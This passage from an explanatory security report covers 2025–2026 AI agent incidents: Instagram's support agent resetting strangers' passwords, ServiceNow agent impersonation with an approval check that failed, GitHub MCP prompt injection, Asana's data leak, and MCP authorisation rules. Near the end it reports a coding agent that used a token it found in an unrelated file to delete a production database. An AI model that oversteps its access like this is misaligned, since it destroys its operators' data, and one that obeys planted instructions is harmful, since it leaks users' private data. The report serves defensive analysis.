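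The counts of exposed Ray servers may not measure the same thing. A cluster of 50 machines could count as one server or as 50, and a scan could include any machine that appears to run Ray or only those whose job API replies. Decoy servers add to the total, and scans can easily miss servers on unusual ports or behind another web server. Thousands of Ray machines were probably online in late 2025, but without knowing how they were counted, we can't tell from these figures whether the number has risen since.

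An exposed server is also not always an exploitable one. For an older version of Ray, the two are close, since a job API that strangers can reach will run their code unless the operator has put a separate login in front of it. A LiteLLM gateway may be online on purpose, with a current version and strong keys. Several of LiteLLM's 2026 flaws also required more than a connection:

| Flaw in LiteLLM | What an attacker needed besides a connection |
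|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, SQL injection in the key check | Nothing, on an affected version |
| CVE-2026-35030, a way around the login | A login method that is off by default |
| CVE-2026-48710, another way around the login | Three particular conditions in the installation |
| CVE-2026-30623, running commands on the server | A valid gateway key |

Suppose a scan finds 10,000 gateways, and 3,000 of them run a version with the first two flaws. All 3,000 could be open to the SQL injection. If one in 20 of those 3,000 uses the optional login method, only 150 are open to the second flaw. It would be wrong to report 10,000 vulnerable gateways for either flaw.

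A version check can also miss an insecure gateway. A fully updated gateway that still has the default master key will pass, but anyone who knows the key can use it. LiteLLM also had a less visible flaw. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how the part of the gateway that connects agents to tools accepted requests even when their tokens failed validation. This token check failed open, as METR's dashboard did, and attackers exploited the flaw against Wiz's decoys.

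To find out how many servers are exploitable, a researcher would have to try the attack on other people's machines, which is usually illegal without permission, but owners can test their own. After the first ShadowRay campaign, Anyscale released a tool that lists the ports a Ray cluster uses and has an outside server try to connect to them. A successful connection proves that the cluster is exposed, but a failed one doesn't rule out exposure, because Anyscale's server tries the address the cluster sends traffic from, and some networks receive connections at a different address.

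## Instagram's support assistant: an agent that reset other people's passwords

In 2026 Meta gave an AI agent some of Instagram's account recovery work, and attackers got the agent to reset the passwords of other people's accounts. Unlike a Ray cluster, which operators usually expose by mistake, an account recovery service has to accept requests from strangers, because the people who need it have lost their passwords and can't log in to prove who they are.

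### What the assistant was for, and what attackers asked it to do

Meta (2026) announced the worldwide launch of its AI support assistant in March and said it would resolve account problems from start to finish. The assistant could report scams, change privacy settings and reset passwords, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

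Demand for better support was high. Two years earlier, US state attorneys general had complained to Meta about stolen accounts. Their letter, NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), quotes a business owner who had lost an Instagram account and never got an answer from the company.

The first press reports of the attack appeared on 1 June. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which a hacker asks the assistant to link a target's username to a new email address. TechCrunch's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes what happened next. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address, the hacker typed the code into the chat, and a button for choosing a new password appeared. The hacker also seems to have used a VPN, which disguises where a connection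 comes from, to avoid Instagram's automatic protections. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

The code proved only that the hacker could read mail sent to an email address they had just provided, though it made the procedure look like a security check. Nothing connected that address to the account. The hacker never needed the owner's email, phone or old password.

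Some attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers claimed that the names they took were worth more than half a million dollars. Other attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the Obama account had been hacked but disputed that the attackers had used this method.

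### The 20,225 accounts, and six weeks without an alarm

US companies often have to report data breaches to state authorities. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. It lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, counts users whose password the tool had reset, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the real owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security,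 reported that Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people", although Meta gave its count as a maximum.

The count excludes accounts where an attacker reset the password but two-factor authentication blocked the login. Attackers could therefore have reset the passwords of more accounts than they entered.

Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said the attack bypassed it entirely. But Meta wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only to accounts without it, and according to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said the same. The hackers and Meta's lawyers have little reason to agree on a false account, so this later version is probably right. The emailed code may have caused the confusion because it looks like a second factor.

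The attacks continued for about six weeks before Meta discovered them on 31 May. Its letter doesn't explain how, but the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram the same day. The flaw may be older than the first known attack. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays 404 Media's finding that messages on Telegram dated it back several months.

Meta's count averages about 450 accounts a day over the period, which would be hard to spot among Instagram's many ordinary password resets. But no reset message should have gone to an address that had never belonged to the account, so a daily comparison of the addresses that received reset messages with the addresses on file could have revealed the problem in April.

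Meta switched off the tool on the day of the discovery and cancelled the reset links it had issued. On 1 June its spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had fixed the issue. The next day more users reported losing access, and hackers on Telegram claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web. The hackers were selling stolen usernames, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Some users may have been late to notice an earlier theft, or run into the security checkpoint that Meta had placed on affected accounts. One route into the tool may also have stayed open longer than Meta said.

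"Fixed" overstated what Meta had done. Four days after Stone's statement, Meta wrote in its letter that it still had to repair the email check and would do so before relaunching the tool.

### Whether the tool "functioned as intended"

Meta's letter says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path", which meant the system did not check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected the request, but it sent a reset link to the stranger's address.

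Many press reports say that hackers tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can be persuaded in the same way as human support staff, whom criminals often talk into handing over accounts.

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the hackers succeeded by persuading the model, Meta should train it to be more suspicious, or instruct it to ask more questions and refuse more often. If the problem was the missing comparison, Meta should fix the software that sends the reset message, and could leave the model unchanged.

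The evidence favours Meta on this point. The video shows a short, polite request whose only false claim was that the account belonged to the person asking. A real owner with a new email address would write much the same thing, so the model could not have distinguished an attacker from an owner using the conversation alone. Personal questions would have been an unreliable check, because a stranger can look up many of the answers for a well-known person and some real owners would fail.

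The phrase "functioned as intended" is harder to defend. Meta built the tool to return accounts to their owners, but it gave thousands of them to other people. The faulty code was in a different component, but Meta chose to connect the agent to that component and was responsible for testing them together. A test with an address that wasn't on the account should have exposed the bug. The explanation also protects the reputation of an AI product that Meta had launched three months earlier, and outsiders can't check it because Meta hasn't published the code or logs.

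The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity, and that Meta lost this step when it automated the work. A careful employee may well have done so, but Goldin's comparison suggests that many would have failed too. Thieves also used to steal usernames by bribing phone company staff to transfer the victim's number. A reset function that refuses unknown addresses would protect the account whether the request came from an AI agent, a tired employee or a corrupt one.

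The Instagram case is a clear example of agent function abuse, with the agent as the confused deputy. The attackers were users of the agent and typed their requests openly, so a filter that searches documents for hidden instructions would have found nothing. The agent's standing instructions may not have forbidden anything it did.

### Two versions of a reset function

Meta hasn't published its code, but a simplified function is enough to show the difference between the two repairs. In this version, the agent supplies both the username and the email address:

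```
reset_password(username, email):
    send_reset_link(account = username, to = email)
```

The function does not check the address it receives. If an attacker types a target's username and their own address, the agent copies both into a tool call, and the function sends the reset link to the attacker. The only possible protection is the model's judgement about whether the person in the chat is telling the truth.

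The safer version accepts only a username and finds the address itself:

```
reset_password(username):
    email = verified_address_on_file(username)
    send_reset_link(account = username, to = email)
```

Even if an attacker tricks the model into treating them as the account's owner and making any tool call they want, the model can't choose where the reset link goes. It can choose which account to reset, but the function has no input for an address. If the model adds one anyway, the software ignores it or rejects the call. Whichever username the attacker tries, any reset link goes to the mailbox that the account's owner confirmed earlier.

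An attacker can still annoy people with unwanted reset messages, so the function needs a limit on how many it sends. But that is the worst an attacker can do through this function, whichever model the company uses and however clever the attacker's story is.

The guarantee holds only if the function does not return the link to the agent, because a fooled agent could paste it into the chat. The function should report only that it has sent a message. There must also be no other tool that lets the agent replace the address on file, since an attacker could ask for a new address and then request the reset. The request in the Instagram video was to link a new address, so a company that repaired only the reset function could leave the same attack possible in two steps. The guarantee also fails if the attacker already controls the owner's mailbox, because the link will reach them there.

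Meta plans a slightly different repair, which will compare the address in the request with the information on the account before starting a reset. This gives the same protection if the comparison always runs. But Meta's description of a separate code path suggests that requests could reach the reset by more than one route, and that at least one route lacked the check. A function that looks up the address itself protects every route that uses it, and programmers who add routes later don't have to remember to include the comparison.

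The online shop could identify Maria from her login session, but an account recovery service can rely only on details the owner registered before the problem began.

The safer function makes recovery difficult for people who have also lost access to their old mailbox, because it sends the link there. They are among the users who most need help. A company could offer them another procedure, such as sending a code to a phone number already on the account, or waiting a few days after warning the old address. These alternatives are slower than a chat that Meta says typically responds in under five seconds. They also have to run in ordinary software, because if someone could persuade a model to waive the delay with a convincing story, the original weakness would return.

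### ServiceNow: running agents under someone else's name

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for internal services such as IT support. Employees can order equipment or report a problem through its chatbot, Virtual Agent. An API also lets them reach the chatbot from other applications, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, without logging in to ServiceNow.

In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in this arrangement. *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello, describes how an outsider who knew an employee's email address could run AI agents as that employee.

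Like the shop's order system, ServiceNow has to establish which program is calling and for whom. The outside application may identify itself with a secret that works like a password. ServiceNow then links the person to a ServiceNow account, and everything that follows happens with that account's permissions.

When ServiceNow extended the API to AI agents, it added new connections that used the same secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any organisation where the connections were active. The connections required only an email address to link a person to an account, so ServiceNow treated anyone who supplied the secret and an administrator's address as that administrator. These messages bypassed the organisation's usual login page, so any second factor required there did not apply.

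Costello says the two weaknesses would have done little harm by themselves. For example, an attacker could have sent IT staff a message in an administrator's name but could not have read the reply. The older chatbot followed workflows that developers had fixed in advance. An AI agent can use its tools to carry out instructions in ordinary language, so the same false identity became much more useful to an attacker.

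Costello also found an internal workflow that let a user with the right permissions run any active agent, even one that a company had installed and forgotten. Customers generally believed that nobody could run an agent until they had made it available in a chat channel.

For the demonstration, Costello used a record-management agent that ServiceNow supplied with the product. The agent had a tool that could create a record in any database table. Costello, who started without an account, posed as an administrator and told the agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator's role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in with full control of the system.

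ServiceNow had set the tool to require supervision, so the agent stopped to ask for confirmation before each change. The question went to a preset address where Costello could not see it, but he sent his approval anyway and the agent continued. ServiceNow was asking the supposed administrator to approve his own request. The check could have helped only if the question had reached the real administrator, perhaps on their phone, and the agent had accepted no answer from anywhere else.

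AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts a week later, according to The Hacker News (2026). ServiceNow also gave the fix to customers that run the software themselves. They had about ten weeks to install it before the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026).

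That statement is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attacker's actions would probably appear in the logs under the name of the impersonated employee. An investigator would need to look for unusual use of the new connections. ServiceNow could do this for the systems it hosts, but it may not be able to see the logs of customers that run their own. AppOmni, which sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. The demonstration supports calling the flaw serious, but not calling it the most severe.

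ServiceNow replaced the secrets and removed the record-management agent. Costello argues that this stops the attack he demonstrated but not similar ones, because customers can build agents that are just as powerful and connections that are just as permissive. He recommends reviewing agents before release, switching off those that nobody uses, and requiring a second factor when the system links a person to an account. The second factor would have stopped the attack before any agent ran. Costello warns that customers must both select it in the settings and make sure that the script that links the accounts carries out the check.

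### The wrong address and the right one

Neither system checked that the attacker controlled the email address linked to the account. Instagram's assistant accepted proof that the attacker controlled an unrelated address, while ServiceNow accepted the correct address without any proof of control.

Instagram's software had a record of the account's owner but did not use it when deciding where to send the link, so the agent served the wrong person. ServiceNow's software mistook the attacker for another user and applied that user's permissions. According to ServiceNow's description, reproduced in *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute, an attacker could do whatever the impersonated user was entitled to do, so someone posing as a junior employee would have had a junior employee's access.

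An ownership check like the online shop's would not have helped ServiceNow, because it would have compared the record with the false identity and found a match. Even a well-designed reset function can fail in this situation. Costello chose the new account's email address in his instructions to the agent, so that address was on file when he used the "forgot password" page.

| Change | Effect on the Instagram attack | Effect on the ServiceNow attack |
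|---|---|---|
| A model that is harder to persuade | Might refuse some thieves, and some owners | Little, since administrators do create accounts |
| A code sent to the address already on file | Stops the takeover | Stops the impersonation, if linking requires the code |
| A second factor | Blocked the login where the owner had turned it on | Stops the impersonation, if linking requires it |
| Removing the function from the agent | Closes this route, but also ends automated recovery | Stops the demonstrated account creation, but not the impersonation |

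Administrators could have reduced the damage at ServiceNow by giving fewer people full control, but somebody has to hold that role, and the email addresses of IT staff are rarely secret. A more lasting fix is to change how the agent identifies users. When an employee writes from Slack, ServiceNow relies on another program to identify them. These connections used an email address for this, which anyone with the shared secret could fill in.

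## The Model Context Protocol: passing a user's permissions to an agent's tools

The connections that let Costello pose as an administrator were built by ServiceNow for its own product only. Many companies now connect agents to their systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules influence how thousands of separate programs identify the user an agent is working for. The AI developer Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading the software kits for building MCP programs more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

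### The parts that MCP connects

Suppose Daniel works at the online shop and asks an AI assistant on his laptop which supplier deliveries are late. The shop keeps its delivery records in a project tracker run by an outside company. In MCP's terms, the assistant is the host. A component inside it, the client, connects to a tool server that can list a project's tasks. The tool server gets its answers from an outside service, here the tracker's API and the database behind it.

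The tool server gives the client a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool.

A local tool server runs on Daniel's laptop, can access the same files he can, and takes any credentials it needs from the laptop's settings. A remote tool server is a web service, so anyone who finds its address can use it unless it checks who is calling. Padilla (*Exposed by Design*, 2026) points out that developers often put remote servers on cloud platforms that give every program a public address and do not require a login. MCP's authorisation rules cover only servers that communicate over the web.

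### From Daniel's login to the database query

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, describes how Daniel's permission reaches a remote tool server. The client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and returns the address of a file that names its authorisation server, the service that logs users in and issues tokens. The client opens Daniel's browser at that service. He enters his password there, so neither the assistant nor the tool server receives it. He also approves a list of scopes, such as permission to read tasks.

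The browser then returns a one-time code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. An attacker might intercept the code, so the client generates a secret before the login and sends the authorisation server only a value computed from it. To get the token, the client must send the secret itself. This technique is called PKCE (proof key for code exchange).

The client attaches the token to every request. The tool server checks that the token is genuine, still valid and meant for this server, and that its scopes cover the request. If Daniel later asks the assistant to close a task and the token doesn't allow it, the server can refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can ask Daniel to approve it. The first token can therefore grant very little access.

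The tool server still has to fetch the records. If they belong to another company's service, it usually needs a second token from that service's authorisation server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found this kind of arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they tested in depth. But if the tracker company runs the tool server itself, the server may query the database with one credential that can read every customer's records. In that case Daniel's permission has to be part of the query:

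```
SELECT task, due_date
FROM tasks
WHERE organisation = (organisation in Daniel's verified token)
  AND due_date < today
```

Without the third line, the database would return late tasks from every company that uses the tracker. The organisation, like Maria's identity in the shop's chat, must never come from the model's output. MCP's authorisation rules do not cover this query, because they stop applying once the tool server has checked the token.

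### What each version added

Model Context Protocol (2024), the first specification, contained none of these rules. It left authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP having started as a way to connect tools on a single machine.

The March 2025 version of the protocol added OAuth but still allowed a tool server to issue its own tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June, the maintainers made a dedicated authorisation server responsible for logging users in and issuing tokens (Parecki, 2025). Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes the next set of changes, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists those of July 2026.

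| Version | Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Clients must use PKCE | A thief exchanges an intercepted code for a token |
| June 2025 | A token must name the server it is for | A fake server uses the token at the real one |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself by a web address it controls | A stranger registers under a familiar program's name |
| November 2025 | Clients can request scopes as they need them | A token carries far more access than the task requires |
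| November 2025 | Users must approve the installation of a local server | A link or web page starts a program on the user's machine |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server replied, if the reply names one | A client sends a login code to the wrong service |
| July 2026 | Clients must not reuse their own credentials at a different authorisation server | One service receives credentials meant for another |

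The March 2025 and July 2026 versions of MCP both make authorisation optional. Their OAuth rules apply only to developers who choose to support authorisation, so a remote server without any login can still comply with the specification. Accounts of these versions often say incorrectly that MCP now requires OAuth. Zhou and colleagues call it mandatory from March 2025, and SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) says the July 2026 version mandates it.

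### Why a token must name its server

The audience of a token is the server it is meant for. *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, a post on den.dev by the MCP maintainer Den Delimarsky, uses a phishing example to show why the audience matters. A customer copies the address of a travel-booking tool server from a blog post without noticing that it has a capital I in place of a small l. The fake server has copied the real server's public file, which names the real authorisation server, so the customer logs in on the genuine page. The client receives a genuine token and sends it to the fake server, which can then use it at the real server to read the customer's data.

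Under the June 2025 rule, the client has to include the tool server's address when it requests a token. It uses the address it is connected to, so the fake server cannot substitute the real server's address. The authorisation server records that address in the token, and a tool server must reject any token issued for a different server, so the thief's token works only at the fake server. The login page can also display the address, so the customer has a chance to spot the wrong letter.

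The protection works only if the authorisation server supports it. Delimarsky called it a "best-effort" measure because an authorisation server could ignore the address and issue a token anyway. Model Context Protocol (2026) still includes the same condition. A tool server that relies on an authorisation server that ignores the address may have to reject its own customers' tokens to follow the rule, which gives its developers a reason to skip the check.

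### Why a server must not pass a token on

The specification forbids the tool server from forwarding Daniel's token to the next service, even though an agent should act on the authority of the user it serves. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others. The next service may also log a forwarded request under the wrong program's identity, and rate limits or checks that depend on the caller may not work.

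With a separate token, the next service can tell that the tool server is calling and that it is calling for Daniel. Chandramouli and Butcher want both facts checked at every hop.

Separate tokens create another risk, because a tool server often uses one fixed identity at the outside service for all its clients. After Daniel approves that identity once, the outside service may store a cookie in his browser and skip the approval page the next time. An attacker can then register their own client with the tool server and send Daniel a link that starts a login. If he opens it, the cookie lets the login proceed without his approval, and the attacker's client receives a code it can use to get access to his data. This makes the tool server a confused deputy. To prevent this, the tool server must get Daniel's approval for each client by name before it contacts the outside service.

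The July 2026 version removed sessions, which had linked a client's requests together. A tool server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished order, now gives the client an identifier to send back with each request. This makes the server's developers responsible for another check, because the server has to confirm that the identifier belongs to the user sending it, as with Maria's conversation number. The security guidance recommends storing each record under the user's identity, taken from the verified token.

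Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new version shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers, and Akamai gave a similar warning before the release. The concern is reasonable, but developers needed this check with the old sessions too. Attackers could steal session identifiers, and the guidance for earlier versions has a section on such theft.

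### GitHub: a valid token and a hostile issue

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that an attacker could steal private data through GitHub's MCP server without breaking any of these rules. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can usually report a problem with a public project by filing an issue. A malicious issue could take control of a user's agent and make it leak data from private repositories.

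The user in the demonstration had one public and one private repository, and worked on them through the Claude Desktop application. The attacker put instructions in an issue on the public repository. When the agent read the issue, it followed the instructions and collected private information about the user. Willison notes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the server also let the agent submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Anyone can read pull requests on a public repository.

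According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack did not exploit a bug in the server. The agent could reach the private repository because it worked through the user's account. Naming the right server in the token would not have helped, since the token was already being used at the right server and belonged to the right user.

A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the theft. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) recommends giving an assistant access only to the repositories it needs. This works well for a single task, but a developer who uses one assistant for everything would have to change tokens whenever they changed projects.

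The user could also have inspected each action before approving it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow" instead. That is understandable, because an agent that asks for approval dozens of times an hour saves little work.

In August, GitHub (2025) added a scan for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan blocks the theft of these valuable credentials, but it would probably miss private plans or personal details, which do not look like passwords. Researchers have also designed agents that restrict tool calls according to where the data came from.

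### Asana: the wrong customer's data

Asana, which sells project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their projects through AI assistants. On 4 June it found that the server could show users data from other organisations. Nudge Security reports that the data included tasks, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected. No outsider had broken in, and the reports do not mention anyone tricking a model.

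Asana took the server offline on 5 June and restored it on 17 June, according to Particle.news' *Asana Restores AI Integration Server After Customer Data Leak*. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that customers heard about the bug on 16 June, 12 days after Asana found it. Asana offered them logs of their users' activity and, according to UpGuard, asked them to delete any data that did not belong to them. Asana itself could hardly retrieve the data, because customers' assistants might already have copied it into conversations or documents.

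Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* attributes the exposure to stored results. Servers often keep the answers to recent queries so that they can respond faster next time. Adversa says Asana's server returned stored answers without checking again which organisation was asking, so one company could receive another's. Asana does not appear to have confirmed this. If Adversa is right, storing each answer under the organisation named in the verified token would have prevented the leak, much as the third line of Daniel's query prevents one.

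Asana's failure came after the token check, so a better token would not have prevented it either. A customer could log in properly, hold a narrowly scoped token for the right server, and still receive another customer's files. Limiting tokens to certain projects, which would have helped at GitHub, might not have helped here if the server did not apply the limit when it returned stored answers. Asana needed to test the server with two organisations making similar requests at the same time. Greg Pollock of UpGuard told Lyons (2025) that companies should strictly separate customers' data and log everything, including the queries that models generate.

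### The "lethal trifecta"

In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simple test for combinations of tools. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to receive the data

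GitHub's server provided all three by itself, but a user can also combine them by connecting tools that seem safe separately. Suppose Daniel's assistant is connected only to a project tracker. Only his colleagues can write in the tracker, and its tools cannot send anything outside the company. The assistant has access to private data but lacks the other two. If Daniel adds a tool that reads web pages, he supplies both. A web page can contain hostile instructions, and requesting a page sends its full address to the site's owner, so the assistant could leak private data by putting it in the address.

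The test therefore has to cover everything connected to the agent. Neither the tracker company nor the maker of the web tool can apply it, because neither knows what else Daniel has installed. In a passage quoted in jsr6720's *AI, LLM and attack vectors*, Willison likewise warns that vendors cannot protect people who mix tools themselves.

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every hostile instruction it reads, so this test is more dependable than asking how well a model resists prompt injection. It is harder to apply than it looks, though, because people overlook ways for data to leave. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes an attack on Atlassian's MCP server in which an outsider submits a malicious support ticket, an employee's agent processes it with internal permissions, and the agent writes the stolen data into the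 outsider's own ticket. The employee might have thought of writing to the ticket as updating an internal record.

The same attack could alter data inside the company, which the test does not cover. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files or redirect parcels is dangerous even if it has no private data and cannot send anything out. The test also covers only attacks in which someone plants instructions. At Asana nobody planted any, and at Instagram the attackers made their requests openly.

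It is also pass-or-fail, and many useful agents fail. An assistant that reads a customer's email and writes replies has all three elements whether it can see one folder or ten years of correspondence. A company that decides to use such an assistant anyway needs another way to judge how much access is reasonable.

### How many servers check who is calling

Zhou and colleagues made the most detailed survey of authentication on deployed MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. In a random check of 100, one was not an MCP server.

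Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one server meant for internal use exposed a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records.

The researchers then tested 119 OAuth servers, less than 5% of the 2,428 OAuth servers, for nine kinds of flaw and found at least one in each. The tests needed dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register without a person's approval, and only 1,118 servers advertised it. They also removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The result shows that flaws are common on servers that let clients register without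 approval, but not that every OAuth server has one.

The most common flaw, on 114 of the 119 servers, was that registration let an anonymous client choose any return address for login codes. An attacker could register their own address and then persuade a user to log in through a prepared link. On 81 servers, clients could leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it.

Padilla's figures look much worse partly because Padilla counts servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a key. Padilla searched 11 sources, including software registries and public certificate logs, and confirmed 640 servers in July 2026. Of the 414 tested more closely, 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The remaining difference may reflect where each study looked, since Padilla's sources include sites where hobbyists publish projects.

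Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without access controls, although one server can offer several. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers release servers quickly without a security review. The disappearances may also mean that many were short-lived experiments, which would make them less secure but also less important.

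*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) took a third approach and scanned the published code of 14,353 servers in a registry without contacting any of them. This method can cover servers behind a company's firewall, but it cannot show how an operator has configured them. About half the servers had no stars, which users can give a project to show approval. If most servers have few users, the share of servers with a flaw may be very different from the share of users at risk.

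All three studies cover missing logins better than excessive permissions. Zhou and colleagues tested for nine flaws, but these did not include tokens with too much access, which was the problem at GitHub, or tool servers that accept tokens meant for other servers. They do cite research by Huang and others, who found that servers commonly reuse one caller's stored authorisation for later requests, whoever makes them.

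### Whether the protocol or its implementers are at fault

MCP launched without authentication, and its maintainers have since changed the authentication rules four times. Zhou and colleagues think this pace helps explain the flaws, because many developers built only what a connection needed to work. Developers also adopt new versions slowly. In January 2026, the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than the November version, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026). Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

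By contrast, Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes apply long-familiar OAuth ideas, and that companies need to follow established practice consistently instead of inventing a new model for agents. Research on OAuth outside MCP partly supports this view. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, so a flaw on every MCP server tested is less remarkable than it sounds. But attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the ordinary providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers, so MCP still looks worse on that point.

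Developers are to blame for some of these flaws. The specification has required PKCE since March 2025, so developers whose servers accept logins without it have ignored a clear rule. Asana's leak was also a mistake in one company's software. The registration flaw is harder to blame on developers alone. The March 2025 version recommended dynamic registration and required return addresses to be either on the user's machine or HTTPS addresses. An attacker's website can easily use HTTPS, so a server that accepted its address was following that rule. The maintainers now discourage dynamic registration, but their policy keeps discouraged features in the specification for at least 12 months.

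Servers without a login resemble Ray clusters, whose developers left protection to the operator. Optional authorisation is easier to justify in MCP, because a server that searches public documentation does not need to identify its users. A stricter rule might also change little, given how many developers overlooked the PKCE requirement. A safer default in the official software kits would be more effective. As with Ray, a kit could require a token only for connections from other machines, unless the developer states that the server is public.

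According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), the rules do not cover the agent's identity, authorisation of each request, delegation from one agent to another, or audit records. A token can identify Daniel, but it may not show the tool server which of his agents is using it or what he asked that agent to do. In August, Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) made agent identity a priority for future versions. They have since announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) that they will publish two versions a year, which should give developers more time to prepare for each change.

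## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a production database

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent sent one request with a genuine token belonging to PocketOS, and the hosting provider's API carried it out. Nobody had attacked PocketOS or misled the model. MCP's planned work on agent identity could help a server detect that an agent is calling, but it would not establish whether anyone wanted the result.

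### From a staging task to the live database

The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was part of Cursor, a popular code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The company's hosting provider, Railway, also ran the live system, which developers call production.

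During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail differed from what another part of the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage that holds a database's files. It found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also gave access to every other function of Railway's API, including volume deletion. The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

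Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By Crane's account, nobody gave the agent the token. The difference is small in practice, because an agent that can read a developer's files can use any working credential in them, regardless of which tools its settings list.

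Railway's website had safeguards against deletion that its API lacked. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the website's dashboard allowed only administrators to make destructive changes, and asked for a second factor if the customer had set one up. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before destroying anything, so that they could cancel. The API checked only the token before deleting the volume.

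Simplified code in the same post shows a risky design choice even in the newer system. The function deletes a volume immediately if the request does not specify a delay, or if the user's identity or the record of the change is missing. This resembles a check that fails open, because missing information leads to an irreversible deletion. However, the agent's request may never have reached this function. Cooper said it went to an older endpoint that had no delay.

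### The outage and the recovery

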